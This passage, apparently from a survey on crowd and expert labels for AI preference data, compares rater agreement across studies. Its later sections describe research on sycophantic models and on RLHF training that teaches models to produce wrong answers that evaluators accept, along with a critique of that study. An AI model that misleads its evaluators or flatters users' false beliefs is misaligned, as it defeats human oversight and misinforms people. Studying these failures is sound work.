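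The match rate rises when the crowd and the experts make the same errors. If the "experts" for the paracetamol pair were literature students, they might choose the dangerous answer as readily as the crowd did. How well a match rate supports the crowd's labels therefore depends on who the experts were and what they did before choosing.

### Votes from chatbot users

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) compared experts' judgments with votes from users of a public website. Users type any prompt, read responses from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The researchers randomly sampled 160 votes from contests between GPT-4-Turbo and each of two weaker models. Berkeley graduate students then judged the same pairs, checking facts with a search engine and spending three to five minutes on each pair.

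| Match rate | GPT-4-Turbo against Llama-2-13B | GPT-4-Turbo against GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| User and expert 1 | 72.8% | 73.8% |
| User and expert 2 | 77.8% | 83.1% |
| Expert 1 and expert 2 | 89.8% | 79.4% |

In the contests with Llama, users agreed with an expert on about 75% of pairs, while the experts agreed with each other on about 90%. In the contests with GPT-3.5, the gap was only about one percentage point, and users agreed with expert 2 more often than expert 1 did.

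With three sources of labels, we can estimate each one's accuracy as we did for Nina, Omar and Pia. The estimates for users are 78% against Llama and 87% against GPT-3.5. Those for the two experts are 90% and 99% against Llama, and 83% and 95% against GPT-3.5, so users fall between the experts in the second set. These estimates are rough because they ignore ties and assume independent errors, and because each match rate, with 160 votes, has a standard error of about 3 points.

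Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to users who made mistakes or missed factual errors. Users preferred GPT-4-Turbo to Llama in 81.2% of contests, and the experts did so in 89.4% and 86.9%. These win rates fit that explanation, but they would also fit careless voting, because random mistakes pull any win rate towards 50%.

These results are fairly favourable to crowds, since each vote came from one person, with no majority to correct a slip. That person also wrote the prompt and knew what they wanted from it. The experts' main advantage may have been the search engine and extra time, which a developer could also give crowd raters. However, the models date from 2023, and casual readers may find it harder to spot mistakes in responses from today's models.

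*VisionArena* (2024) found a similar result for AI models that can discuss images. Three PhD students judged 100 pairs that users had voted on. With ties excluded, users agreed with the students on 72% of pairs, and the students agreed with one another on 77%. With ties included, the figures were 56% and 59%.

### Two crowd raters and two experts on every pair

Few public preference datasets allow a larger comparison, because many have one rater per item or don't record who gave each label. MultiPref is an exception, with 10,461 pairs of responses from six models. Two crowd raters and two screened experts labeled each pair on a five-point scale.

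*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) uses MultiPref to measure how much the choice of rater pool affects the labels. It is an August 2026 preprint by a single independent researcher.

The two experts who labeled each pair disagreed 50.1% of the time. Jha's rules for resolving splits mention only three labels (A, B and tie), so the disagreements seem to be about which response won, if either, rather than by how much. There is no equivalent figure for the two crowd raters, so we can't tell which pool was more consistent.

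Jha based the main result on the 2,885 pairs (27.6% of the total) where the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowd raters, because a pool of two has no majority when its members disagree. The experts' label differed from the crowd's on 23.6% of these pairs. The two pools chose opposite winners on 9.2% of the pairs, and on another 14.4% one pool apparently called a tie while the other chose a winner.

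A developer who checked only one pool would have found perfect agreement on all 2,885 pairs, but on about 265 of them, both raters in one pool chose A and both raters in the other chose B. If one response is better in each of those pairs, one pool or the other was wrong each time. The error rate on the 2,885 pairs, averaged over the two pools, is then at least 4.6%, and it is higher if all four raters chose the worse response on any other pair.

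The 9.2% doesn't show that crowd raters and experts judge differently, because random error could produce a similar figure. Suppose all four raters came from the same population, and each was right 80% of the time on a two-way choice, with independent errors. Both pairs would be internally unanimous on 46% of items, and on 11% of those the pairs would pick opposite winners. A better test would compare two experts with two other experts, but MultiPref has only two experts for each item.

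Jha's second dataset, MT-Bench, comes closer to that test. It is a set of 80 questions for comparing chat models, introduced in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). Some of its response pairs have labels from both the people who built the benchmark and recruited experts, mostly graduate students. On 246 items, each group was unanimous. The two groups' labels differed on 30.5% of these items, including 8.5% on which they named opposite winners.

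The two MT-Bench pools contradicted each other about as often as the crowd and the experts did in MultiPref, even though neither pool was an ordinary crowd. The 8.5% is only 21 items, and the questions and models differed from MultiPref's. Still, the similar rates suggest that much of the conflict in MultiPref would remain if experts had supplied both sets of labels.

### How the treatment of split votes changes the result

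To use all 10,461 pairs, an analyst needs a rule for pools whose two raters disagree. One possible rule ranks A above B and B above a tie, so a pool with one vote for A and one for B gets the label A. Jha tried several rules.

| How split pools are labelled | Labels differ | Opposite winners | Models that change rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split pools left out | 23.6% | 9.2% | 0 of 6 |
| Every split becomes a tie | 41.2% | 2.5% | 0 of 6 |
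| A over B over tie | 44.9% | 29.8% | 0 of 6 |
| B over tie over A | 36.6% | 9.4% | 0 of 6 |
| A over tie over B | 49.8% | 16.8% | 4 of 6 |

The share of pairs with opposite winners ranges from 2.5% to 29.8%, although the votes are the same throughout. If every split vote counts as a tie, only unanimous pools can have opposite winners. The number of such pairs then stays at about 265 while the total rises from 2,885 to 10,461, so the share falls from 9.2% to 2.5%.

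The 29.8% results largely from the labeling rule, under which a single vote for A decides the label even if the other rater in the pool chose B. Two pools can therefore receive opposite labels when three of the four raters chose B.

Jha describes the 9.2% as a floor, because pairs on which raters are unanimous tend to be easier. That is reasonable for these raters, but the figure for all pairs depends on how splits are counted. If two experts disagree because the responses are about equally good, it makes sense to count the pair as a tie, and the pools then contradict each other less often.

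Jha also reports that the pools' labels differed about as often when the two models were close in quality (48.1%) as when they were far apart (51.4%). These rates average about 50%, which is close to the result for only one rule in the table, A over tie over B. Jha regards the changed ranking under that rule as an artefact of B winning more often than A in this dataset. The similar rates are therefore weak evidence that difficulty doesn't matter.

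### Why the same ranking can hide different labels

The crowd's labels and the experts' labels put MultiPref's six models in the same order under the rule Jha used for the main ranking. The two sets of labels also agreed on the order of the six models in MT-Bench. A developer might conclude that the choice between crowd and expert raters doesn't matter.

A model's ranking averages thousands of labels, so reversals in opposite directions can cancel out. Each model in MultiPref appears in about 3,500 pairs. If the crowd reverses the experts' choice on 300 of them, 150 in the model's favour and 150 against it, the model's win rate doesn't change. But a reward model learns from the individual labels, including the 300 reversed ones. Jha suggests that reward-model training would inherit the disagreement but didn't test this.

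The ranking also stayed the same partly by luck. Changing the rater pool moved the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 points. Random disagreement would account for shifts of roughly one point, so the pools probably have slightly different preferences. The gaps between neighbouring models were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points. Jha estimates that the two models separated by 0.8 points had a 38% chance of swapping places.

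When Jha repeatedly resampled the items and recalculated both rankings, at least one model changed position in 28% of the resamples. If more models were spread evenly over the same range of win rates, the probability of at least one change would be 86% for ten models and over 99.9% for twenty. This extrapolation assumes that the shifts for different models are independent and follow a bell curve, which is hard to verify with six models.

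### AI judges that lean towards the crowd

Developers increasingly use language models to judge responses, and they validate these judges by measuring how often they match human labels. Jha tested three freely available models on a sample of 2,500 MultiPref pairs, showing each pair in both orders. The table covers the pairs on which a judge gave the same answer in both orders.

| Judge | Matches the experts | Matches the crowd | Difference |
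|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.9% | 53.8% | 6.9 points |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% | 5.2 points |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 43.2% | 46.9% | 3.7 points |

All three judges matched the crowd more often, and none of the 95% intervals for the difference included zero. But Jha had planned to use a different main measure, which covers all the sampled pairs. On that measure, the differences were 2.6, 4.3 and 2.2 points, and two of the three intervals reached zero. An earlier run of the second model, with half as many pairs, had also missed the threshold Jha set in advance.

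Jha first thought that noise in the judges' answers was hiding part of the effect. If so, judges less affected by the order of the responses should have leaned further towards the crowd. They leaned less, so Jha withdrew the explanation. Another possible explanation is that the judges were trained on crowd labels, but Jha had no information about their training data and couldn't test this.

If the lean is real, a developer who used an AI judge to check crowd labels would find them slightly better than they are. This effect is small compared with the judges' inconsistency. The least consistent of the three reversed its choice on 44.6% of pairs when the order changed.

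### Tasks on which crowds have matched experts

The classic evidence for crowd labels comes from *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (Snow, O'Connor and colleagues, 2008). Ten Mechanical Turk workers labelled each item in five language tasks that experts had already labelled.

In one task, crowd workers and experts rated how strongly 100 headlines expressed emotions such as anger and joy. A single worker's ratings had an average correlation of 0.42 with the experts' ratings, compared with 0.58 for another expert's. Averaging several workers' ratings raised the correlation, and it took four workers on average to match one expert. The number needed varied from two for anger to nine for surprise, and for fear even ten workers fell just short.

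Workers also did well on tasks with definite answers. When they judged whether one sentence followed from another, the majority answer of ten workers matched the expert label on 89.7% of items. Experts had agreed with each other on 91% of items in one part of that dataset and 96% in another.

In another task, workers read 177 passages containing the word "president" and decided whether it meant the head of a company, the head of the United States or the head of another country. The majority disagreed with the expert label on only one passage, which was about the Egyptian president. The experts had labelled him the head of a company, and the workers correctly voted nine to one that he was the head of another country.

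Any fluent reader can do these tasks, so averaging removes most of the workers' errors. The tasks don't test how a crowd would handle questions that require knowledge most people lack.

#### A modest alpha with an accurate majority

Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, report a more recent case where agreement among raters was low but their consensus matched expert labels well. Raters used a written definition to classify German TikTok comments as hostile to immigrants or not. This is not preference data, since the raters weren't choosing the better of two responses.

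Six raters from Prolific labelled the comments. The researchers had recruited eight but dropped one for failing attention checks and another who passed them but agreed poorly with the rest. Alpha was 0.49 on 200 comments that all six labelled and 0.43 on 950 comments with three raters each. By the usual convention for alpha, the researchers should have rejected data with agreement this low.

Instead, they asked an expert in the subject to relabel 120 comments without seeing the crowd's labels.

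| Comments | Number | Expert matches the crowd majority |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd unanimous | 81 | 96.3% |
| Crowd split | 39 | 71.8% |
| All | 120 | 88.3% |

The consensus labels matched the expert's much more often than one would expect from the alpha. Unanimity was also a useful signal here, since the expert rejected only 3 of the 81 unanimous labels but 11 of the 39 split ones. With only 81 unanimous labels, their true match rate could plausibly be anywhere from 90% to 99%.

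The expert agreed more with individual crowd raters (average kappa 0.65) than the crowd raters agreed with one another (average kappa 0.47). We would expect this if the raters shared the expert's standard but each made different mistakes in applying it. A majority vote works well in that situation.

The instructions probably explain part of the 88.3% match between the crowd and the expert. In a pilot with other raters, Hakimi and colleagues asked about hostility in a single question, and kappa was only 0.175. They then split it into two questions: does the comment refer to immigrants or immigration policy, and does it portray these groups negatively? The expert answered the same two questions, so the match shows that the crowd applied this definition of hostility correctly, but not that the definition is right. The researchers had only one expert, so they couldn't compare the 88.3% with a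 match rate between experts.

#### A trained crowd reading lung scans

A crowd can match specialists on a medical task with enough training and filtering. In *Gamified Crowdsourcing as a Novel Approach to Lung Ultrasound Dataset Labeling*, Duggan, Jin and colleagues (2023) used an app in which members of the public compete for prizes by labelling medical data. Users looked for B-lines, bright streaks on a lung scan that can indicate congestion, and saw the current label after each answer. Only the most accurate users' votes counted towards the consensus, and about half of those users reported some medical experience.

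The researchers compared each of six experts with the majority of the other five on 198 test clips. The average expert matched this majority on 80.8% of clips, and the crowd consensus matched it on 87.4%. The consensus combined about 41 opinions per clip, so its higher score doesn't show that any one user read scans as well as an expert.

The crowd also did worse on one type of clip than it did overall. About 70% of the clips had no B-lines, and the crowd matched the majority of all six experts on 99.3% of those. On clips with separate B-lines, which required finer judgement, it matched the experts' majority only 50% of the time, compared with 63.9% for individual experts. There were only about 36 of these clips, so the difference could be due to chance. Several of the researchers worked for the company that runs the app or owned shares in it.

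### The same crowd on different questions

*CleanPatrick* (Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues, 2025) used the same company's platform to find faults in a dataset of 16,577 skin photographs. The platform screens its raters for medical knowledge, so they were not an ordinary crowd. The raters answered three kinds of question, and three dermatologists with more than five years of practice then answered the same questions for 400 items of each kind.

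| Question | Crowd matches the dermatologists' majority | Alpha among the dermatologists |
|---|---|---|
| Does the picture belong in a set of skin conditions? | 96% | 0.60 |
| Are these two pictures near duplicates? | 96% | 0.91 |
| Is the diagnosis clearly wrong? | 67% | 0.42 |

The crowd raters came from one platform, worked on the same photographs and went through the same kind of screening, but their agreement with the dermatologists was 29 points lower when the question required a diagnosis. A developer who had tested the crowd only on duplicates would have greatly overestimated its accuracy on diagnoses.

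The dermatologists also found the diagnoses difficult. For a balanced yes-or-no question, an alpha of 0.42 means two of them would agree about 71% of the time, which is not far above the crowd's 67%. We therefore can't tell from the low match rate how much of the problem lies with the crowd. The moderate alpha for whether pictures belong is less worrying, because few pictures were out of place and alpha can be low when one answer is rare.

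Changing the form of the answer can also make a task too hard for a crowd. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues, 2026) compared labels from crowd raters, students, a language model and an expert on the same 1,000 sentences from German restaurant reviews. In the simpler task, the labelers named each topic in a sentence, such as food or service, and said whether the opinion was positive or negative. In the harder task, they also marked the exact words that referred to the topic.

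The researchers trained models on each set of labels and tested the models against a separate set that two experts prepared. They didn't compare crowd and expert labels item by item, so the evidence is indirect. The last two columns give a fine-tuned Llama model's scores, and higher scores are better.

| Source of labels | Agreement, simple task | Agreement, harder task | Model score, simple task | Model score, harder task |
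|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd | 79.0 | 32.4 | 85.6 | 65.5 |
| Students | 63.4 | 50.5 | 85.7 | 69.3 |
| Language model, run five times | 97.2 | 90.2 | 84.9 | 66.2 |
| Expert | – | – | 86.4 | 71.5 |

On the simple task, crowd labels were nearly as useful as expert labels. On the harder task, they were six points worse, and the gap was wider for two other models the researchers trained. Crowd raters marked too much text as one phrase or split one phrase into several. In this case, low agreement among crowd raters correctly indicated that their labels were worse.

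Elsewhere in the table, agreement was a poor predictor of label quality. The language model's labels agreed with each other almost perfectly, but they gave the lowest score on the simple task and the second lowest on the harder one. The students' agreement on the simple task was low partly because two of them misread the instructions and labelled topics that the sentence never mentioned. The students' labels still trained a model as good as the crowd's, probably because the other students outvoted those two.

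The expert labels had a built-in advantage because the expert followed the same guidelines as the people who prepared the test set. A model trained on the expert's labels could therefore learn conventions that raised its test score.

### When the experts disagree

All these comparisons treat the experts as the standard, but experts often disagree. In the lung study, the six specialists were unanimous on only 52.5% of test clips. In *PRBench* (2025), a test of professional reasoning, two experts marked whether AI responses met each item on a detailed list of criteria written by experts. Their kappa was 0.589, which means they would agree about 79% of the time if "met" and "not met" were equally common.

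Experts may disagree because some of them are wrong. If every pair in MultiPref has exactly one correct label out of A, B and tie, experts who disagree on 50.1% of pairs can't average more than 75% accuracy. Some apparent crowd mistakes would then be mistakes by the expert, as with the Egyptian president. The remedy, as with a crowd, is to have more experts label each item and take the majority, or to have them resolve their differences.

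The other reading is that experts can legitimately prefer different responses. Chiang and colleagues found that most disagreements between their experts concerned prompts with no single right answer, where someone could argue for either response. A crowd rater who disagrees with one expert about such a pair of responses may agree with another, so the expert label depends on which expert the developer hired.

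Ties probably explain part of the disagreement in MultiPref. In MT-Bench, human raters matched each other on 63% to 67% of votes when ties were included and on 81% to 82% when they were excluded. If one expert calls a small difference a tie and another picks a winner, they don't contradict each other as they would by picking opposite winners.

The MT-Bench experiment also provides some rare evidence on whether disagreements reflect mistakes or differences of opinion. When a rater's choice differed from GPT-4's, the researchers showed the rater GPT-4's judgement and asked whether it was reasonable. Raters said yes in 75% of cases, but were willing to change their choice in only 34%. Willingness to change suggests that the rater had missed something. In about 41% of cases, raters apparently accepted GPT-4's judgement as reasonable but kept their own, which looks more like a difference of opinion.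 Some raters may have deferred to a confident explanation, so 34% could overstate the share of mistakes.

Unclear instructions can produce the same disagreement. The two experts who prepared the test set of restaurant reviews discussed their differences and clarified the guidelines after each batch. On the harder task, their agreement rose from 63 in the first batch to 77 in the fifth. They had disagreed earlier because they had not settled which words counted as part of a topic, which can happen to careful annotators and is not a matter of taste.

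Disagreements in the same dataset can reflect either mistakes or differences in taste. Two experts could settle a disagreement about the paracetamol pair, but not necessarily one about the goldfish poems. MultiPref's labels alone don't show which kind of disagreement each disputed pair involves, and finding out would require the experts' reasons or a second round of judgement. A match rate that counts every departure from an expert as a crowd error will overstate the crowd's mistakes on matters of taste and miss any mistakes the experts share with the crowd.

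## Experiments that reveal errors raters share

Comparing crowd labels with expert labels rarely shows why they differ, but experiments can get closer to the cause. In one design, researchers change a single feature of a response, such as its tone, and see whether raters' judgements change. In another, researchers give raters responses they already know to be correct or incorrect and see which mistakes the raters miss. If a confident tone makes most raters overlook the same false claim, their errors have a common cause, as in the misleading-cue example.

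Most of these experiments report an average error, which doesn't show how often raters agree on a wrong label. An average error of 30% could come from scattered mistakes that a majority vote would mostly correct, or from all the raters being wrong on the same 30% of pairs. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to report how many raters made the same mistake on the same item, or how often the majority was wrong.

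An average error above 50% implies some false consensus, because fewer than half the raters are wrong on any item where the majority is right. If the average error is 70%, the majority must be wrong on at least about 40% of items. If every rater erred on those items and half erred on the rest, the average would be 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 70%. For an average error e above one half, the minimum share of items with a wrong majority is 2e − 1.

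### Confident tone and missed factual errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, tested whether attentive crowd raters notice factual errors. Their raters came from Prolific, spoke English as a first language and had a 100% approval rating on earlier tasks. One group checked AI responses to requests for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to instructions. They looked for ten kinds of error, including factual mistakes, repetition and refusal of a reasonable request. A separate group scored the same responses for overall quality from 1 to 5.

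As an attention check, some pairs included a response that the same model had written for a different prompt. Raters scored it below the other response more than 97% of the time, so nearly all of them were reading. Agreement about errors, measured with Gwet's AC1, ranged from 0.64 for factual mistakes to 0.94 for refusals, and the researchers called these scores good. However, two raters who each flagged a random 16% of responses without reading them would also score about 0.64.

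The misplaced responses also revealed a mistake that attentive raters tended to share. Raters marked these responses as factually wrong and self-contradictory more often than other responses, although neither fault depends on the prompt and raters had instructions to judge facts regardless of the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters formed a bad first impression and then saw errors that weren't there.

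In a second experiment, the researchers added hidden instructions to the prompts to vary the assertiveness and complexity of 1,500 new responses. They labelled 300 responses themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table gives the share of responses marked as containing each error, leaving out refusals. "Misrepresents the prompt" means the response changed information the user supplied.

| Instruction to the model | Factual error: crowd | Factual error: researchers | Misrepresents the prompt: crowd | Misrepresents the prompt: researchers |
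|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Be authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| Use short words and simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 4.1% | 16.7% |
| Use long words and technical terms | 4.4% | 18.6% | 2.4% | 10.2% |

As responses became more assertive, the researchers found more factual errors and the crowd found fewer. The crowd reported more than half as many errors as the researchers did for cautious responses, but less than a tenth as many for authoritative ones.

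One weakness is that the researchers served as the experts. They had designed the experiment, and they concede that their labels were not strictly unbiased. Being stricter than the crowd would explain a constant gap, but not one that widens with assertiveness. The small sample is a bigger problem. The reported percentages are consistent with 6 factual errors in 48 cautious responses and 14 in 57 authoritative ones, so the 17-point difference between the two gaps has a standard error of roughly 8 points. The effect is probably real, but the experiment doesn't measure it precisely.

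The instructions also changed more than the tone, since cautious responses tended to be shorter and make fewer factual claims, and therefore had fewer chances to be wrong. A cleaner test would keep the claims fixed and rewrite only the wording around them.

Hosking and colleagues did not report how many raters missed the same error. The agreement scores came from the first experiment and the researchers' own labels from the second, so nobody can match the two item by item. In the first experiment, though, each response got the error label that most of its raters chose. If the second worked the same way, as its "similar annotation setup" suggests, most raters must have chosen the wrong label for about 22% of the authoritative responses.

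Assertive responses also received higher quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68. The researchers say they can't tell which causes which, since a good response may also sound confident. But the quality scores depended little on accuracy. In a statistical model of the first experiment's scores, refusals lowered scores most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the prompt had much less effect.

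### Convincing answers that confirm a user's mistake

*Sycophancy* is the tendency of an AI system to tell users what they want to hear. In a preference task, raters can face a choice between a sycophantic response that supports a user's false belief and one that corrects it.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had crowd workers compare responses to 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space. For each one, five workers chose between a response that agreed with the user and one that explained the mistake, making 1,330 comparisons in total. The false beliefs were the users', so the workers had no view of their own to defend. The workers had passed two rounds of screening and were told not to check facts elsewhere.

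People tended to prefer the truthful response, but they did so less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise as false. The researchers ranked difficulty by how likely an AI model, Claude 2, thought each claim was to be true. They plotted the human results without stating percentages in the text. (The 45% that they give for the hardest misconceptions is how often a reward model preferred the sycophantic response.)

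Sharma and colleagues reported the choice of the majority of five raters as well as that of the average rater, so this experiment measured false consensus directly. Whenever the majority chose the sycophantic response, the consensus label was wrong. The researchers list combining more people's preferences as one possible remedy, which suggests that majorities did better than individuals.

The comparisons were also harder to judge than ordinary pairs. To make the sycophantic responses persuasive, the researchers told a model to deceive, generated 4,096 versions of each response and used a reward model to pick the best. They describe no such selection for the truthful responses. They also acknowledge that the answer key may contain mistakes. For example, one of the "hardest" misconceptions, that an average woman who struggled with her weight founded Weight Watchers, is roughly true. The experiment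 therefore shows that a model optimised to fool screened raters can do so, but not how often raters are fooled in normal data.

Sharma and colleagues studied ordinary labelling by analysing 15,000 pairs of responses from a public Anthropic preference dataset. GPT-4 compared the responses on 23 features, and the researchers calculated how each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's views was consistently among the strongest predictors, and truthfulness also made a response more likely to win. No single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points. The analysis measures an average tendency, so it doesn't show whether several raters made the same mistake.

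Later work suggests the tendency is fairly weak and depends on context. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined that dataset and two others, including votes from Chatbot Arena. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but the two responses in a pair were often equally validating, and the largest differences often came where agreeing with the user was appropriate. If a user is right, a rater who prefers the response that says so hasn't made an error.

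Crowd raters don't seem to like flattery for its own sake either. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite responses to exaggerate one feature while keeping the rest as similar as possible. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the majority vote was taken as the human preference. People chose the flattering version about 50% of the time, compared with 75% to 85% for AI judges. With 100 pairs, the human figure could be off by 10 points either way.

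These results are compatible with those of Sharma and colleagues. Raters can easily spot empty praise, such as telling a user that their question is insightful, but a rater who doesn't know the subject has no obvious reason to reject a well-argued false claim. The paracetamol pair poses the same kind of risk. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) argues that if raters reward agreement with false claims, a reward model can learn that agreement is good.

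### Wrong answers that survive inspection

Training a model on human approval might also teach it to make mistakes that people don't notice. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by measuring how well people judged a model's answers before and after such training.

In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, hired through the freelancing site Upwork, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program worked, and could write tests and run it. Both groups were more qualified than typical crowd raters. The researchers had also trained them, dropped candidates who did poorly and offered more money for correct verdicts.

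To train models on the reading task, the researchers used two reward models, one based on human judgements of similar arguments and one on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they imitated a hurried evaluator by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests.

| Task and training signal | Wrong outputs accepted, before training | Wrong outputs accepted, after training | All verdicts wrong, before | All verdicts wrong, after |
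|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

After the model's training, evaluators approved its outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the outputs were barely more likely to be correct. Evaluators tried at least as hard as before. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after training, and on the programming task they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests after training.

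Two of the average error rates in the table are high enough to imply that most raters would accept some of the same wrong answers. If evaluators accept 65.1% and 70.2% of wrong answers on average, the majority of a large panel of similar people would accept at least 30% and 40% of them, respectively. The programming figure of 47.9% is below one half, so it implies no such minimum.

The programming task also produced stronger evidence of shared error. Evaluators' verdicts had a correlation of 0.49 with the program's correctness and 0.63 with one another. If correctness were the only thing linking two evaluators' verdicts, the correlation between them would be 0.49 × 0.49 = 0.24, so the evaluators must also have been responding to something else in the programs.

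Evaluators shared errors partly because they ran similar checks. In a pilot, they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided large or complicated inputs. One evaluator judged a faulty program correct after it passed all four of their tests, although it passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. Another evaluator who tried similar inputs would probably have made the same mistake. Passing the two simplest tests had a correlation of 0.59 with the verdicts, which would account for a correlation of about 0.35 between evaluators, so similar tests don't fully explain the shared errors.

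In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll challenge the paper's claim about training. They reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs may explain much of the result by making the training setup unrealistic and easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim. In the full version of their critique, they say they don't question the general idea that optimising for human feedback creates incentives to mislead people. According to a reader's comment on a forum copy of the critique, Wen defends the setup as realistic.

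The criticism weakens the case that ordinary training makes models more misleading, but experienced evaluators still accepted many of these wrong outputs, and their verdicts on programs were still closely linked. If the training was faulty, however, the outputs may not resemble those that raters normally see. The models were also small, with about seven billion parameters, and are now well out of date.

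Plausible wrong answers can fool a majority without any special training. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people who saw an AI answer without sources or an explanation agreed with 78.2% of wrong answers and 67.2% of right ones. They were also more confident about the wrong answers and spent less time on them. Because agreement with wrong answers averaged 78.2%, a majority must have accepted more than half of them. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot answered correctly, and they warn against generalising from this result. A preference dataset may contain few questions that difficult.

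### Length, lists and formatting

Length and formatting are easier to notice than factual errors, so raters may use them as shortcuts. Hosking and colleagues found that people gave longer responses higher quality scores until repetition became a problem. But they compared different responses, so some of the longer ones may have scored higher because they were more informative.

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to separate length from content by padding responses without adding substance. They exaggerated five features in all, and the correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred by people was slightly negative, averaging −0.12. People therefore generally didn't favour padding, jargon and vagueness. AI judges and reward models were much more likely to favour them, so people may be the better raters in this respect.

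Raters did, however, tend to prefer lists. In 2,500 pairs from a dataset used to train reward models, people chose the response with a list 65.5% of the time when only one of the two had one. In the researchers' controlled pairs, reward models chose the list about 90% of the time and disagreed with the human majority about 15% of the time. This suggests that the majority chose the list in roughly three quarters of cases, even though the rewriting was meant to leave the content unchanged.

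*Judging the Judges* (2026), another controlled comparison, found a weaker preference for formatting. Two people chose between versions of 30 responses with and without headings, bullets and bold type, and preferred the formatted version 57% of the time. Four of five AI judges preferred it 17 to 40 percentage points more often than the people did. With only 60 human verdicts, the true human rate could be from about 45% to 70%, so this result doesn't contradict the stronger preference for lists.

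Neither experiment showed that raters were wrong. A list can make instructions easier to follow, and if the aim is to record what readers like, three votes for the list may be correct. To reveal a shared error, researchers would have to pair a neatly formatted wrong answer with a plain correct one and count how often the majority chose the wrong answer. Until they do, a shared preference for lists is better evidence of why raters agree than of whether they are right.

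### Time, sources and explanations

If raters share errors because they lack information or time, a developer can supply both. The simplest remedy is to allow web searches, but this may not be enough. Hosking and colleagues told the raters who looked for errors to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, and the crowd still reported far fewer factual errors than the researchers did. A likely reason is that the raters worked quickly. They received 60p for each pair and typically earned over £13 an hour, so they spent less than three minutes checking two responses for seven kinds of error.

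Time was probably just as important in Wen and colleagues' reading task. Evaluators had three minutes for passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take about 15 minutes to read at a normal pace. They could search for relevant lines but couldn't read the whole text, so they had difficulty refuting arguments based on selective quotation or invented evidence. The correct answers came from three to five other people who had worked without a time limit. The experiment therefore used agreement among unhurried people to identify the errors of hurried ones, which gives some support to relying on agreement among careful raters. It didn't vary the time limit, so we can't tell how many errors a longer one would have prevented.

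*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) tested two aids for people checking AI-generated answers against a source document. Some participants had only the document, some also saw passages picked out by a search method, and others saw an explanation written by a language model. Both aids made checking more efficient, but people who saw the explanations relied more on the AI's answers and were worse at detecting wrong ones. The passages were a good compromise for simple checks. For complex ones, the researchers think sending people to the full document may produce more accurate verdicts.

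These results concern individual accuracy, and the effect on a consensus label could be larger. If a developer shows every rater the same explanation, a mistake in it can mislead all of them, as can happen when they all copy the same chatbot. Passages can also mislead raters if the search misses the crucial line, but they let a rater compare the answer with the source.

An unreliable assistant may still be useful if raters can see its evidence. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes experiments in which an AI assistant helped raters check the accuracy of individual sentences. The assistant was less accurate than the raters on the difficult sentences selected for the experiments. The researchers reasoned that its verdicts might do harm, but the search results and website quotations it supplied might still help. A developer could test this on a small set of known errors by giving one group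 of raters only the evidence and another group both the evidence and the verdict, then comparing how often each group's majority was wrong.

Changing the questions can also direct raters' attention. Hosking and colleagues asked some people to check for specific errors before giving an overall score, and others to give only the score. Scores from the first group were more closely related to almost every kind of error. A checklist can therefore make raters give more weight to the errors they find, but it won't help with the ones they miss. In this experiment, the raters with the checklist overlooked most of the factual errors in authoritative responses.

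## What high-agreement labels do to a reward model

When raters overlook the same errors, for example in confident responses, a reward model trained on their labels will also fail to penalize those errors. The harm from labeling mistakes depends on whether they are random or shared across raters.

### Random errors weaken a preference

In the Bradley-Terry formula, P is the probability that a rater prefers the first response. Suppose raters also flip their labels at random with probability e. The dataset then records a preference for the first response with probability:

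P × (1 − e) + (1 − P) × e = e + (1 − 2e) × P

Suppose P is the probability that a rater prefers the first response, and e is the fraction of labels that raters flip. The flips multiply the distance between P and 50% by 1 − 2e, so as long as e is below one half, a response that most raters prefer keeps its majority. If the first response leads by 2 points in reward, P is 88%. If raters flip a fifth of their labels, the recorded probability is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.88 = 73%, which corresponds to a lead of about 1 point. The reward model underestimates the lead but still ranks the two responses correctly.

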